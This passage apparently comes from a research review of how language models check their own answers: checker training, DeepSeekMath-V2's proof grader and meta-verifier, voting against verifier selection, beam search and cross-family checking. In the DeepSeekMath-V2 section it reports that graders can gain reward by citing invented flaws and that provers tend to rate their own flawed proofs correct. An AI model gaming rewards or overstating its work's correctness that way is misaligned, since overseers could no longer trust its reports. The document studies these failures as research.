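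Chen and colleagues also tested whether the training helps a model recover from a mistake partway through a solution. They collected a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite it as partial solutions containing errors, and asked the models to continue. The model trained to check reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve did so only slightly more often. Like Tsui's blind-spot test, this test is limited because every item contained an error.

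Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. Compared with ordinary training, it raised average accuracy by 2.5 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the middle one and 1.4 in the largest.

### Solving and checking in the same run

Zhang, Xu and colleagues mix solving problems with judging solutions throughout training. The model judges only solutions from its last 60 training steps, so it practises on its current mistakes. On a single attempt, averaged over five problem sets, joint training beat ordinary training by 3.7 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.7 points in one with 7 billion. When Chen, Wang and colleagues tried similar mixing on their own models, it helped the smallest slightly, made no difference to the middle one and lowered the largest one's score by 1.7 points.

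The models judged their own solutions about as accurately as they would have by giving every solution the same verdict. The 7-billion-parameter model judged its Math500 solutions correctly 87.2% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the untrained model. But it solves 83.6% of those problems, so it would have scored about 84% by accepting every solution. The smaller model judged its AIME 2024 solutions correctly 56.7% of the time. It solves 43% of those problems, so it would have scored 57% by rejecting every solution.

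The verdicts are still useful because the method uses the probability the model assigns to "yes", rather than a plain yes or no. It draws 16 solutions and takes a vote, giving each solution extra weight according to that probability. Compared with an ordinary vote over 16 solutions, this raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 66.4% in the smaller model and from 48.3% to 49.2% in the larger one.

The weighted vote also used more computation. Judging a solution took 35% as many tokens as writing one in the smaller model and 24% in the larger. With the same number of tokens, the ordinary vote could have used about 22 solutions in the smaller model and 20 in the larger. A few more votes would probably not close a gap of more than three points, but they might close one of less than a point.

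### Grading proofs without an answer key

A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a mathematical proof has no final number to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model to grade proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. Complete and rigorous proofs got 1, sound proofs with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs got 0. The grader had to list any problems in a proof and give it a score, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

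A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark but justifying it with an invented flaw. Anyone who follows that criticism to fix the proof will work on the wrong step. So the mathematicians also marked the grader's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the mark. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right mark with invented reasons earned little or nothing.

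The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the grader had trained to get high scores from it. Fresh marks from the mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

The next step was to train a prover. When a model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. The prover's reward therefore depends on both parts:

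reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned mark × quality of the self-criticism

The table gives the highest reward the prover can earn in each case, with a perfect score for self-criticism.

| Grader's mark | Prover's own mark | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

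The prover always earns more reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for failing to report it, and it earns even more for fixing the flaw. The weakness is that the reward depends on the grader's score, which can be wrong. If the grader accepts a flawed proof, the prover earns full reward for declaring it correct.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the grader needs new examples. Shao and colleagues eventually produced these automatically. The system grades each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every criticism repeatedly. If enough of the harshest criticisms hold up, the proof gets the mark those criticisms gave it. If no criticism holds up, it gets a perfect score of 1. The system sends unclear cases to a person or discards them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely, and in spot checks its labels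 agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every run of the grader overlooked a proof's flaws, the proof would enter the data marked as perfect, and the next grader would learn to pass proofs like it.

### What the extra checking added

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues tested revision on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. The average mark was 0.15 for a first attempt and 0.27 with a limit of eight attempts. They also ran 32 such sequences per problem and kept the proof the model marked highest. The selected proofs scored 0.26 without revision and 0.42 with it.

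One sequence of up to eight attempts therefore did about as well as the best of 32 separate first attempts, with at most a quarter as many proofs. This favours revising a proof over generating more new ones. However, DeepSeek's own grader gave the marks, and the prover had been trained to score well with it.

For the hardest problems, the system worked on a far larger scale, starting with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each (4,096 in all). In every round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight assessments, favoring critical ones, and wrote a revised proof for each pair, 512 in total. It stopped after 16 rounds, or sooner if a proof passed all 64 assessments.

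Mathematicians marked DeepseekMath-V2's results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and four plus part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 assessments. When the model failed, it could usually identify the real gaps in its proof. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

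These scores all come from the trained model with the large search, so they can't separate the effect of the training from that of the search. Another result suggests that the search contributes much of the performance. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a system that prompts general-purpose models to check and revise their proofs, without further training. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it also solved five of the six IMO problems. Choosing the best of 32 solutions from the same models scored only 21% to 38%. A strong model can therefore match DeepSeek's result without its training, at least on these six problems.

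### Learning from reference solutions

Marking proofs by hand is slow and expensive. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) avoid it in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* by having a model learn from its own criticism. A model often can't find the flaw in a solution by itself, but can when it has a correct solution to compare. They therefore use the same model as a teacher, which sees the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, and as a student, which sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a criticism, and training shifts its choice of each word towards what the teacher would have written at that point. The student also earns a reward for the right verdict, and after training it can check attempts without the reference.

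Training the student on criticisms the teacher had already written did not help. Wu and Raghunathan suspect that when the student writes on its own, it drifts from the teacher's wording and its training no longer applies.

They tested the method on two groups of maths problems, those that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved in fewer than 20% of attempts and those it solved in none. The model revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds, using either a trained or an untrained verifier. On the first group, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the second, training roughly doubled accuracy, but only to 5.5%. The paper's summary that the method "roughly doubles accuracy on hard math" is true only of the second group.

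The gains on science questions were much larger. Accuracy on the hardest ones was 1.5% with no checking, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. The much larger Qwen3-235B got 8.0% without checking. Wu and Raghunathan repeated the training recipe for science, so this is good evidence that the recipe works in another subject, but not that a verifier trained on maths can check chemistry.

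The researchers also tested whether the content of the criticism matters. They gave the model correct verdicts in every condition and varied only the explanation. On the hard maths problems, the model scored 5.2 points higher with the untrained verifier's criticisms than with a bare statement that the solution seemed to be incorrect. The trained verifier's criticisms added another 3.2 points.

Revision was not always better than starting over. Wu and Raghunathan compared revising one solution with generating the same number of new solutions and keeping one that the verifier accepted. Revision worked better for the original model, but worse for a model that had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to get its first answer right and had never learned to use criticism. The trained verifier improved results with both methods, so better checking helped even when revision was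 the worse method.

Finally, they trained the solver inside the loop, rewarding it for the answer it reached after receiving criticism. This also raised the accuracy of its first answers, before any checking, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems, while further ordinary training added nothing. Most of this gain didn't depend on the reference solutions. Over both groups of problems, first-answer accuracy was 23.7% after ordinary training, 29.8% when the model criticised itself in the loop, and 31.2% with the trained verifier. This supports Chen, Wang and colleagues' finding that practice at checking also improves solving.

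### Learning when to stop

A model that can judge its answers could also decide how long to keep working. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to give a solution, a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1 on each turn. The model stops when its verdict is "correct" and its confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise it revises the solution, for up to ten turns.

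If c is the confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, part of the reward is proportional to:

1 − (c − y)²

This gives the model the most reward when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while a confidence of 1 gets 0.70. The model also loses reward for confidently approving a wrong answer. During training it always continues for three turns, so that it learns what happens after it would have stopped.

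After training, the model averaged 56.3% accuracy over seven maths tests, up from 42.0%, and used three turns on average. When the researchers made the same trained model stop after a fixed number of turns, its accuracy was at most 45.0%. Later turns often replaced right answers with wrong ones. On one set of school maths problems, the model had the right answer at some point in ten turns on 92.5% of questions, but only 73.6% of its tenth answers were right. With its own stopping rule, it got 81.3% right.

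The biggest improvement, from 52.9% to 83.9%, was on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown, like Sudoku, is much easier to check than to solve.

The stopping rule also held up in a compute-matched comparison with majority voting by a model trained only to solve.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 5 answers | 52.9% | 8,800 |
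| Vote over 10 answers | 56.4% | 17,500 |
| Learned stopping rule | 56.3% | 8,560 |

The model is still far too confident. It stopped before the limit on 86.3% of questions, each time with at least 85% confidence that its answer was correct. Early stops with a wrong answer made up 29.9% of all questions, so only about 65% of these confident answers were right. A system that declined to answer the remaining questions, where the model never became confident enough to stop, would lose almost no correct answers.

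Besides voting, the tokens used for checking could go to a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that checking only selected answers avoided many harmful changes, but that a longer first attempt was the most efficient use of computation on both of its main tests. Chen, Lin and Wang did not include a longer first attempt in their comparison.

Training seems to affect whether self-checking is worth the tokens it uses. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared several methods with repeated sampling, using the same number of tokens, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None did significantly better than repeated sampling, and six did significantly worse. All six had the model judge or rewrite its own output. One of them was Self-Refine, which relies on prompts rather than training.

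### Larger models and other subjects

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeekMath-V2 is the exception. It has 685 billion parameters, according to ShiZhen AI's *DeepSeekMath‑V2 Scores 118/120 on Putnam and Achieves Gold‑Level IMO Performance*, but its researchers did not compare it with an equally large model trained only to solve problems. Among the small models, the benefit often shrinks as models get larger. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on verdicts improved a model's judgement of other models' solutions by 16.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only 5.0 at 7 billion. Two or three sizes are too few to predict the effect on a leading commercial model.

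Most of the experiments also use mathematics, where an answer key or an expert can show whether a verdict is right. Companies have started to train models with learned graders in other areas. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used written criteria and a model that grades responses for tasks that are hard to verify. Essays and business advice have no answer key, so a model trained on a grader's verdicts may learn the grader's preferences along with its standards.

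## Is it better to check one answer or to draw many and choose?

Most of the methods in the last two sections start from one answer and try to improve it. A system could instead use the same number of tokens to generate several answers from scratch, but then it has to pick one. It can count how often each answer appears, score each solution with a verifier, or do both, and these approaches don't always select the same answer.

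### Four ways to choose

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the hall example, where the right answer is 313, and a verifier scores each one between 0 and 1. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Scores of the solutions | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 313 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 331 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

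A majority vote returns 303, which has the most votes, and best-of-N returns 331, which has the highest single score. A verifier-weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns the one with the highest total, 313.

Weighted voting does best here only because of the numbers chosen. If 331 had been correct, only best-of-N would have found it. One anomalous score rarely changes the result of a vote, while best-of-N can reject a wrong answer that many solutions share. Weighted voting has some of both advantages, but enough low-scoring solutions with the same answer can still outweigh one good solution.

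The fourth procedure, beam search, uses the verifier before the solutions are finished. The system keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the width. With a width of four, the model might write four possible next steps for each partial solution, which makes 16 candidates. The verifier scores them, the system keeps the best four, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A good verifier would drop "280 plus 42 is 312" as soon as it appeared, so the model wouldn't generate the subtraction that follows. But if the verifier is bad, it could drop the only correct partial solution early, and a later vote could not recover it.

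### Right answers that nobody picks out

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right solution (called pass@k in the first section). On 128 competition problems from the MATH collection, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote, best-of-N and weighted vote, the last two using scores from a model trained to rate responses. With the method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

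Extra samples did not help voting find the right answer where right answers were rare, as the arithmetic of voting predicts. Coverage is worth much more to a programmer with a test suite. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, using the projects' own tests to identify the attempts that worked. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Someone with a maths question and no answer key would have no way to tell which of 10,000 solutions was correct.

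Most of the correct answers came from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses, which gave a better verifier something to detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer to school maths problems and found sound reasoning in 96. Even on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong.

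With newer models, a selector can improve less on a majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 competition problems from 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would have gained about nine percentage points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 answers was right.

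### Ten thousand checks per question

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested how well a model can verify its own answers when compute is not a constraint. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and checked each one 50 times. In every check, it rewrote the solution as a formal argument with theorems, lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a verdict. The solution's score was the average of its verdicts. If the three top solutions scored within 5% of one another but disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. In each comparison, it looked for the points where the two solutions diverged and decided which solution was right there.

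The table shows how many questions it got right. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, and LiveBench is a collection of newer test questions.

| Test | One answer | Vote over 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

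Voting over 1,000 answers per question did not close the gap, scoring 3, 460, 120 and 73. The comparisons mattered most on MATH, where checking without them did slightly worse than voting. Zhao and colleagues think comparisons help because models often overlook an error until they are shown where to look, and a disagreement between two solutions points them to it. The model still has to work out which solution is right. On a set of difficult pairs left over from the experiments, GPT-4o identified the right solution only 43% of the time, worse than guessing, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did so 80% of the time.

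On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. That solution scored 98%, while the best wrong answer scored 76% and no solution with the answer 1 scored above 36%. Best-of-N therefore picked the right answer. A weighted vote would have picked a wrong one, because the 124 solutions together outweigh the correct one even if their scores average only 1%.

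Among questions with at least one right solution, accuracy rose as the pool grew, so the problem described earlier, that a larger pool can make a verifier less reliable, did not appear here. The paper's explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a right solution written clearly enough to verify. A larger pool also has more right solutions, and the verifier needs to choose only one of them.

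All this took about 130 million tokens per question, or roughly $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12. The $12 version cost about as much as a vote over 500 answers, so it provides the study's closest comparison at equal compute. It got 7 questions right on AIME, 456 on MATH, 119 on LiveBench Math and 84 on the reasoning puzzles. Compared with the vote over 1,000 answers, that is clearly more on the reasoning puzzles and slightly fewer on MATH and LiveBench Math. The AIME result also favours checking, but it comes from one run on 15 questions.

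### The same budget for votes or checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, point out that earlier studies had usually compared voting and verification at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of the checks. They count it like this:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

Writing S solutions and checking each one V times takes as much compute as writing S(1 + λV) unchecked solutions, where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. One trained verifier wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions (λ = 2), so eight solutions with 32 checks each took as much compute as 8 × 65, or 520, unchecked solutions.

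With 32 checks per solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched the accuracy of voting on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. But when the computation used for the checks was included, it needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy. The other models and tasks followed the same pattern.

| Model and task | Computation needed to match voting | Later gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
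|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had extra training as verifiers, while the two larger ones only had instructions to check answers. QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model, needed the least extra computation to beat voting. The test sets were small (128 problems for MATH and 64 for GPQA), so a gain of 1.7% on MATH is about two problems.

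The crossover exists because voting stops improving, at around 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. Beyond that point, checking is the better use of compute even if it adds only a little accuracy. This fits the Gemini results, since 10,000 checks per question is far past the point where voting levels off. Checking also helps more on difficult problems, where the right answer is more likely to be in the minority. On the hardest level of MATH, checking solved up to 30% more problems than voting.

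Someone with a compute budget that large still has to divide it between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as the 0.57 power of the budget, and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39 power. If the budget grows 100-fold, the number of solutions should therefore grow about 14-fold and the number of checks per solution about six-fold. The quality of the checks also matters. The untrained verifier needed up to 16 times as much computation to match the trained one.

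### Small budgets favour voting

Few users pay for hundreds of attempts, so comparisons with a handful of answers are closer to everyday use. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, after reinforcement learning had taught them to reason. Each model answered a question four or eight times. The researchers then either took a vote or showed the model all its answers and asked it to choose the best. These are the results on 754 geometry questions:

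| Model | One answer | Own choice of 4 | Vote over 4 | Own choice of 8 | Vote over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 35.1% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 46.4% | 23.5% | 48.3% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 52.1% | 52.3% | 57.7% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 61.9% | 58.9% | 62.1% |

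Voting won nine of these ten comparisons, and all ten on a second test with more varied images. VLAA-Thinker-3B did much worse when it chose among its own answers than when it answered once, apparently because it tended to solve the problem again instead of judging the answers.

However, the set-up made it hard for the checker to do well. The checker made only one judgement per question, and it had to give the number of its choice before explaining it. Across both tests, hiding the image helped in ten comparisons, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. The paper concludes that the models judge better without the image, but a safer conclusion is that the image made no consistent difference, which is still a poor result for a checker of geometry.

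Sharma and Jain (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time*, also found that voting helped more than self-review. According to their abstract, voting over six answers added 9 to 15 points, though the one comparison they give in detail shows a rise from 56.2% to 64.9%, just under nine points. Having the model criticise and revise its answer raised accuracy from 47.2% to 50.6%. The two methods had different starting points, and voting used six full answers while the review took three steps (an answer, a critique and a revision). The model was also small and had no reasoning training, like the models that gained little from Self-Refine in the experiments described earlier.

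Reasoning models seem to have the same problem. After the vote over 16 responses, Ma and Zhang had each of their three models write eight more, and replaced the winner if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer. This changed the result in only 1% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses disagreed with one another 60% of the time and agreed on the same wrong answer 31% of the time. In a separate experiment, the base model judged each of the five leading answers four times. Overturning the vote only when the verdicts were unanimous raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

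A self-check can't easily overturn a vote because agreement is already strong evidence. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), answers to school maths problems were right 77.8% of the time when they had three votes out of four and 9.7% of the time when they had one, so the popular answer was eight times as likely to be right before any check. When the model checked an answer and approved it, the odds that the answer was right rose by a factor of only about 1.6. Approval from a stronger model raised them by a factor of between 12 and 49, depending on the test.

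Voting also leaves few errors to correct when most of a model's answers are right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared voting with a verifier's choice, using 32 answers per problem. Where most of those answers were right, voting was correct on 99.7% of the school maths problems and the verifier on 92.7%. Both were correct on about 99% of such Countdown puzzles.

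### When a wider search makes answers worse

Beam search depends on the verifier at every step, so the verifier's errors can do more damage. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, treat a score as the true quality of a partial solution plus random noise. Suppose one of n candidates is right, its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. Any particular wrong candidate is as likely to score too low as too high. But the highest-scoring wrong candidate is usually one that got lucky, and its expected bonus is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus cancels the right candidate's advantage when

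n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

That happens at between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, at about eight if Δ is twice σ, and at about 91 if Δ is three times σ. If the number of candidates is the square of the width, the maximum widths are one, two and nine, so a somewhat better scorer can support a much wider search.

The researchers tested this on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it and needs no extra training. The other was a verifier trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning.

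| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained verifier, width 1 | Trained verifier, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With perplexity as the score, the wider search brought no benefit and may have done harm. The standard errors for Llama and Mistral at width four are about three points, so the harm is less certain than the lack of benefit. On one biology question, the search scored a wrong path above the right one, at −3.0405 to −3.0496. In biology, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections. Developers can check for such near-ties in a short trial, without knowing the right answers, before widening the search.

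For a search to end up less accurate than a single attempt, its scores have to favour certain wrong steps systematically. Random noise alone doesn't fully explain the drop. The formula assumes one right candidate however many the model writes, but a wider search normally produces more right candidates too. Even with one right candidate among 16, a score that favours it at all will pick it more often than a random choice would. Perplexity could easily favour such wrong steps, because a familiar phrase is predictable whether or not it is true.

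### Using the score without always taking the top

In Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, the method by Fadeeva and colleagues that an earlier section introduced, the model proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α

V is the verifier's estimate that the step is correct, Q is a second verifier's estimate that the solution so far will lead to the right answer, and α sets how much to trust them. If the system rejects the step, the model proposes another. After five rejections, the system draws one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five complete solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

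Suppose V × Q is 0.72 for one step and 0.36 for another. With α at 1, the system is twice as likely to accept the first step as the second. With α at 5, it is 32 times as likely, while beam search would always choose the first over the second.

Q is included because a step can be correct without bringing the search closer to a solution. On an olympiad problem about a sequence of numbers, a beam search that used only V computed the terms one by one up to the 21st. Every step was correct and the steps shown had perfect scores, but the search never reached the argument that solves the problem.

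In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B wrote the solutions, and verifiers based on a model with 7 billion parameters checked them. Accuracy is the average over five tests of maths, science, common sense and logic. Token counts and computation (in trillions of operations) are per MATH problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
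| Vote over 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted vote over 25 | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search using V | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search using Q, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search using V did worse overall than generating a single solution, despite using about 160 times as much computation. It helped on MATH, which is close to the verifier's training data, but hurt on science, common sense and logic. When the researchers increased the search budget on samples of 100 problems, beam search also got worse on science questions and olympiad problems, while the new method held up better.

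The new method wrote about as many tokens as the plain vote over 25 solutions but used more than six times the computation, because the verifiers are larger than the model they check. The same computation would have allowed a vote over roughly 160 solutions, although the vote's accuracy might have levelled off before then. The method was 3.7 points more accurate than weighted voting and used only 15% more computation. That lead shrinks to two points if the weighted vote scores each solution by its weakest step instead of multiplying the scores of all its steps. The best value of α also came from the same tests, and the method scored only 59.5% with α at 1.

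Some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge of the subject. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, argues more generally that a verifier's gain over voting reflects both its skill at choosing answers and its skill at the task. Having a 7-billion-parameter model solve the problems directly would help separate the two.

The verifier can also cause the method to get a question wrong when a plain vote gets it right. One question asks whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". The plain vote gave the correct answer, yes. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions that looked for a connection in meaning between the words, so both the weighted vote and the new method answered no. The plain vote was partly lucky, since one of the solutions counted as "yes" contained reasoning that "pink" would not be on the page.

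## Does a second model catch errors that the first one misses?

A stronger model's approval is much better evidence that an answer is right than a model's approval of its own work, as the previous section reported. The stronger model may be a better checker because it is better at maths, or because it makes different mistakes. Only the second reason would justify using an equally capable model from another company as the checker.

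Some business leaders now use one AI system to fact-check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on AI output that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

### Four degrees of independence

The least independent checker is the same model working in the same context, which still contains its earlier mistakes. Starting a fresh context removes those mistakes, but the model's weights are the same, so it can make them again for the same reasons. Another model from the same family (a group of related models, usually from one company and in several sizes) has different weights but similar training. A model from a different family has less in common with the first, although most developers train on much of the same public text.

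| Checker | Sees the earlier reasoning | Same weights | Similar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same model, fresh context | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another model of the same family | No | No | Yes |
| Model of a different family | No | No | In part |

A fresh context should help most with models that have the blind spot Tsui measured, which is small or absent in most reasoning models. It cannot remove a model's preference for its own work, such as the one Anthropic's engineers describe in Claude, if that preference comes from the weights.

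### Checking within and across families

Lu and colleagues compared the last three arrangements in the table, using 21 models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems and then judged solutions, including its own, in a separate prompt where they were labelled as a student's answers. The nine problem sets covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition maths, common sense and expert knowledge.

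The main measure was verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions, slightly larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers. More accurate models accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Self-checking produced almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families.

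Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already caught whatever errors they could while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In the same study, Qwen models solved more problems after reasoning training. They also accepted more of their own wrong answers, but became better at checking answers from other model families.

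Differences in the solvers' ability, rather than family, may explain some of this pattern. When a strong model checks other families, many of the solutions come from weak models, which make obvious mistakes and have a lot of room to improve, whereas its own solutions contain only a strong model's mistakes. A fairer test would compare verifiers of equal ability, some from the solver's family and some not, on the same solutions.

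Another analysis in the paper comes closer to that test. Lu and colleagues measured how predictable each solver's text was to each verifier, relative to that solver's average across all verifiers. Verifiers passed more wrong answers when the text was more predictable to them. Because the measure compares different verifiers on the same solver, the solver's strength is unlikely to explain the result. This suggests that models accept faulty reasoning more easily when it resembles their own, even in a separate prompt that attributes it to a student.

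Some of the model families in the study were also related. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company, and the DeepSeek models were Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's reasoning. Unrelated models might therefore benefit more from checking one another. The benefit would still depend on the task. Gains from using a verifier were larger for maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same facts as producing it.

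### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the solver's strength in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and language reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. The table shows how well one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, judged maths solutions by a weaker and a stronger model. The last column is calculated from the verifier's miss rate, generously assuming that it never rejects a right answer.

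| Solver | Wrong answers that the verifier passed | Largest increase in the odds after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 1.2 times |

The verifier's approval of the stronger model's answer is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is correct. Both are Qwen models, but that is not the main cause, because nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. Weak models' wrong solutions often contained contradictions or basic calculation errors. Strong models were more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, which left fewer visible signs of a mistake.

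Verifiers rejected more right answers on hard problems than on easy ones, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on hard problems they often compared a right answer with their own wrong one. About 39% of the false rejections on hard problems involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

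A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, the verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard language problems the verifiers did worse than guessing. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o's checks raised answer accuracy by at most about ten points, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped nearly as much.

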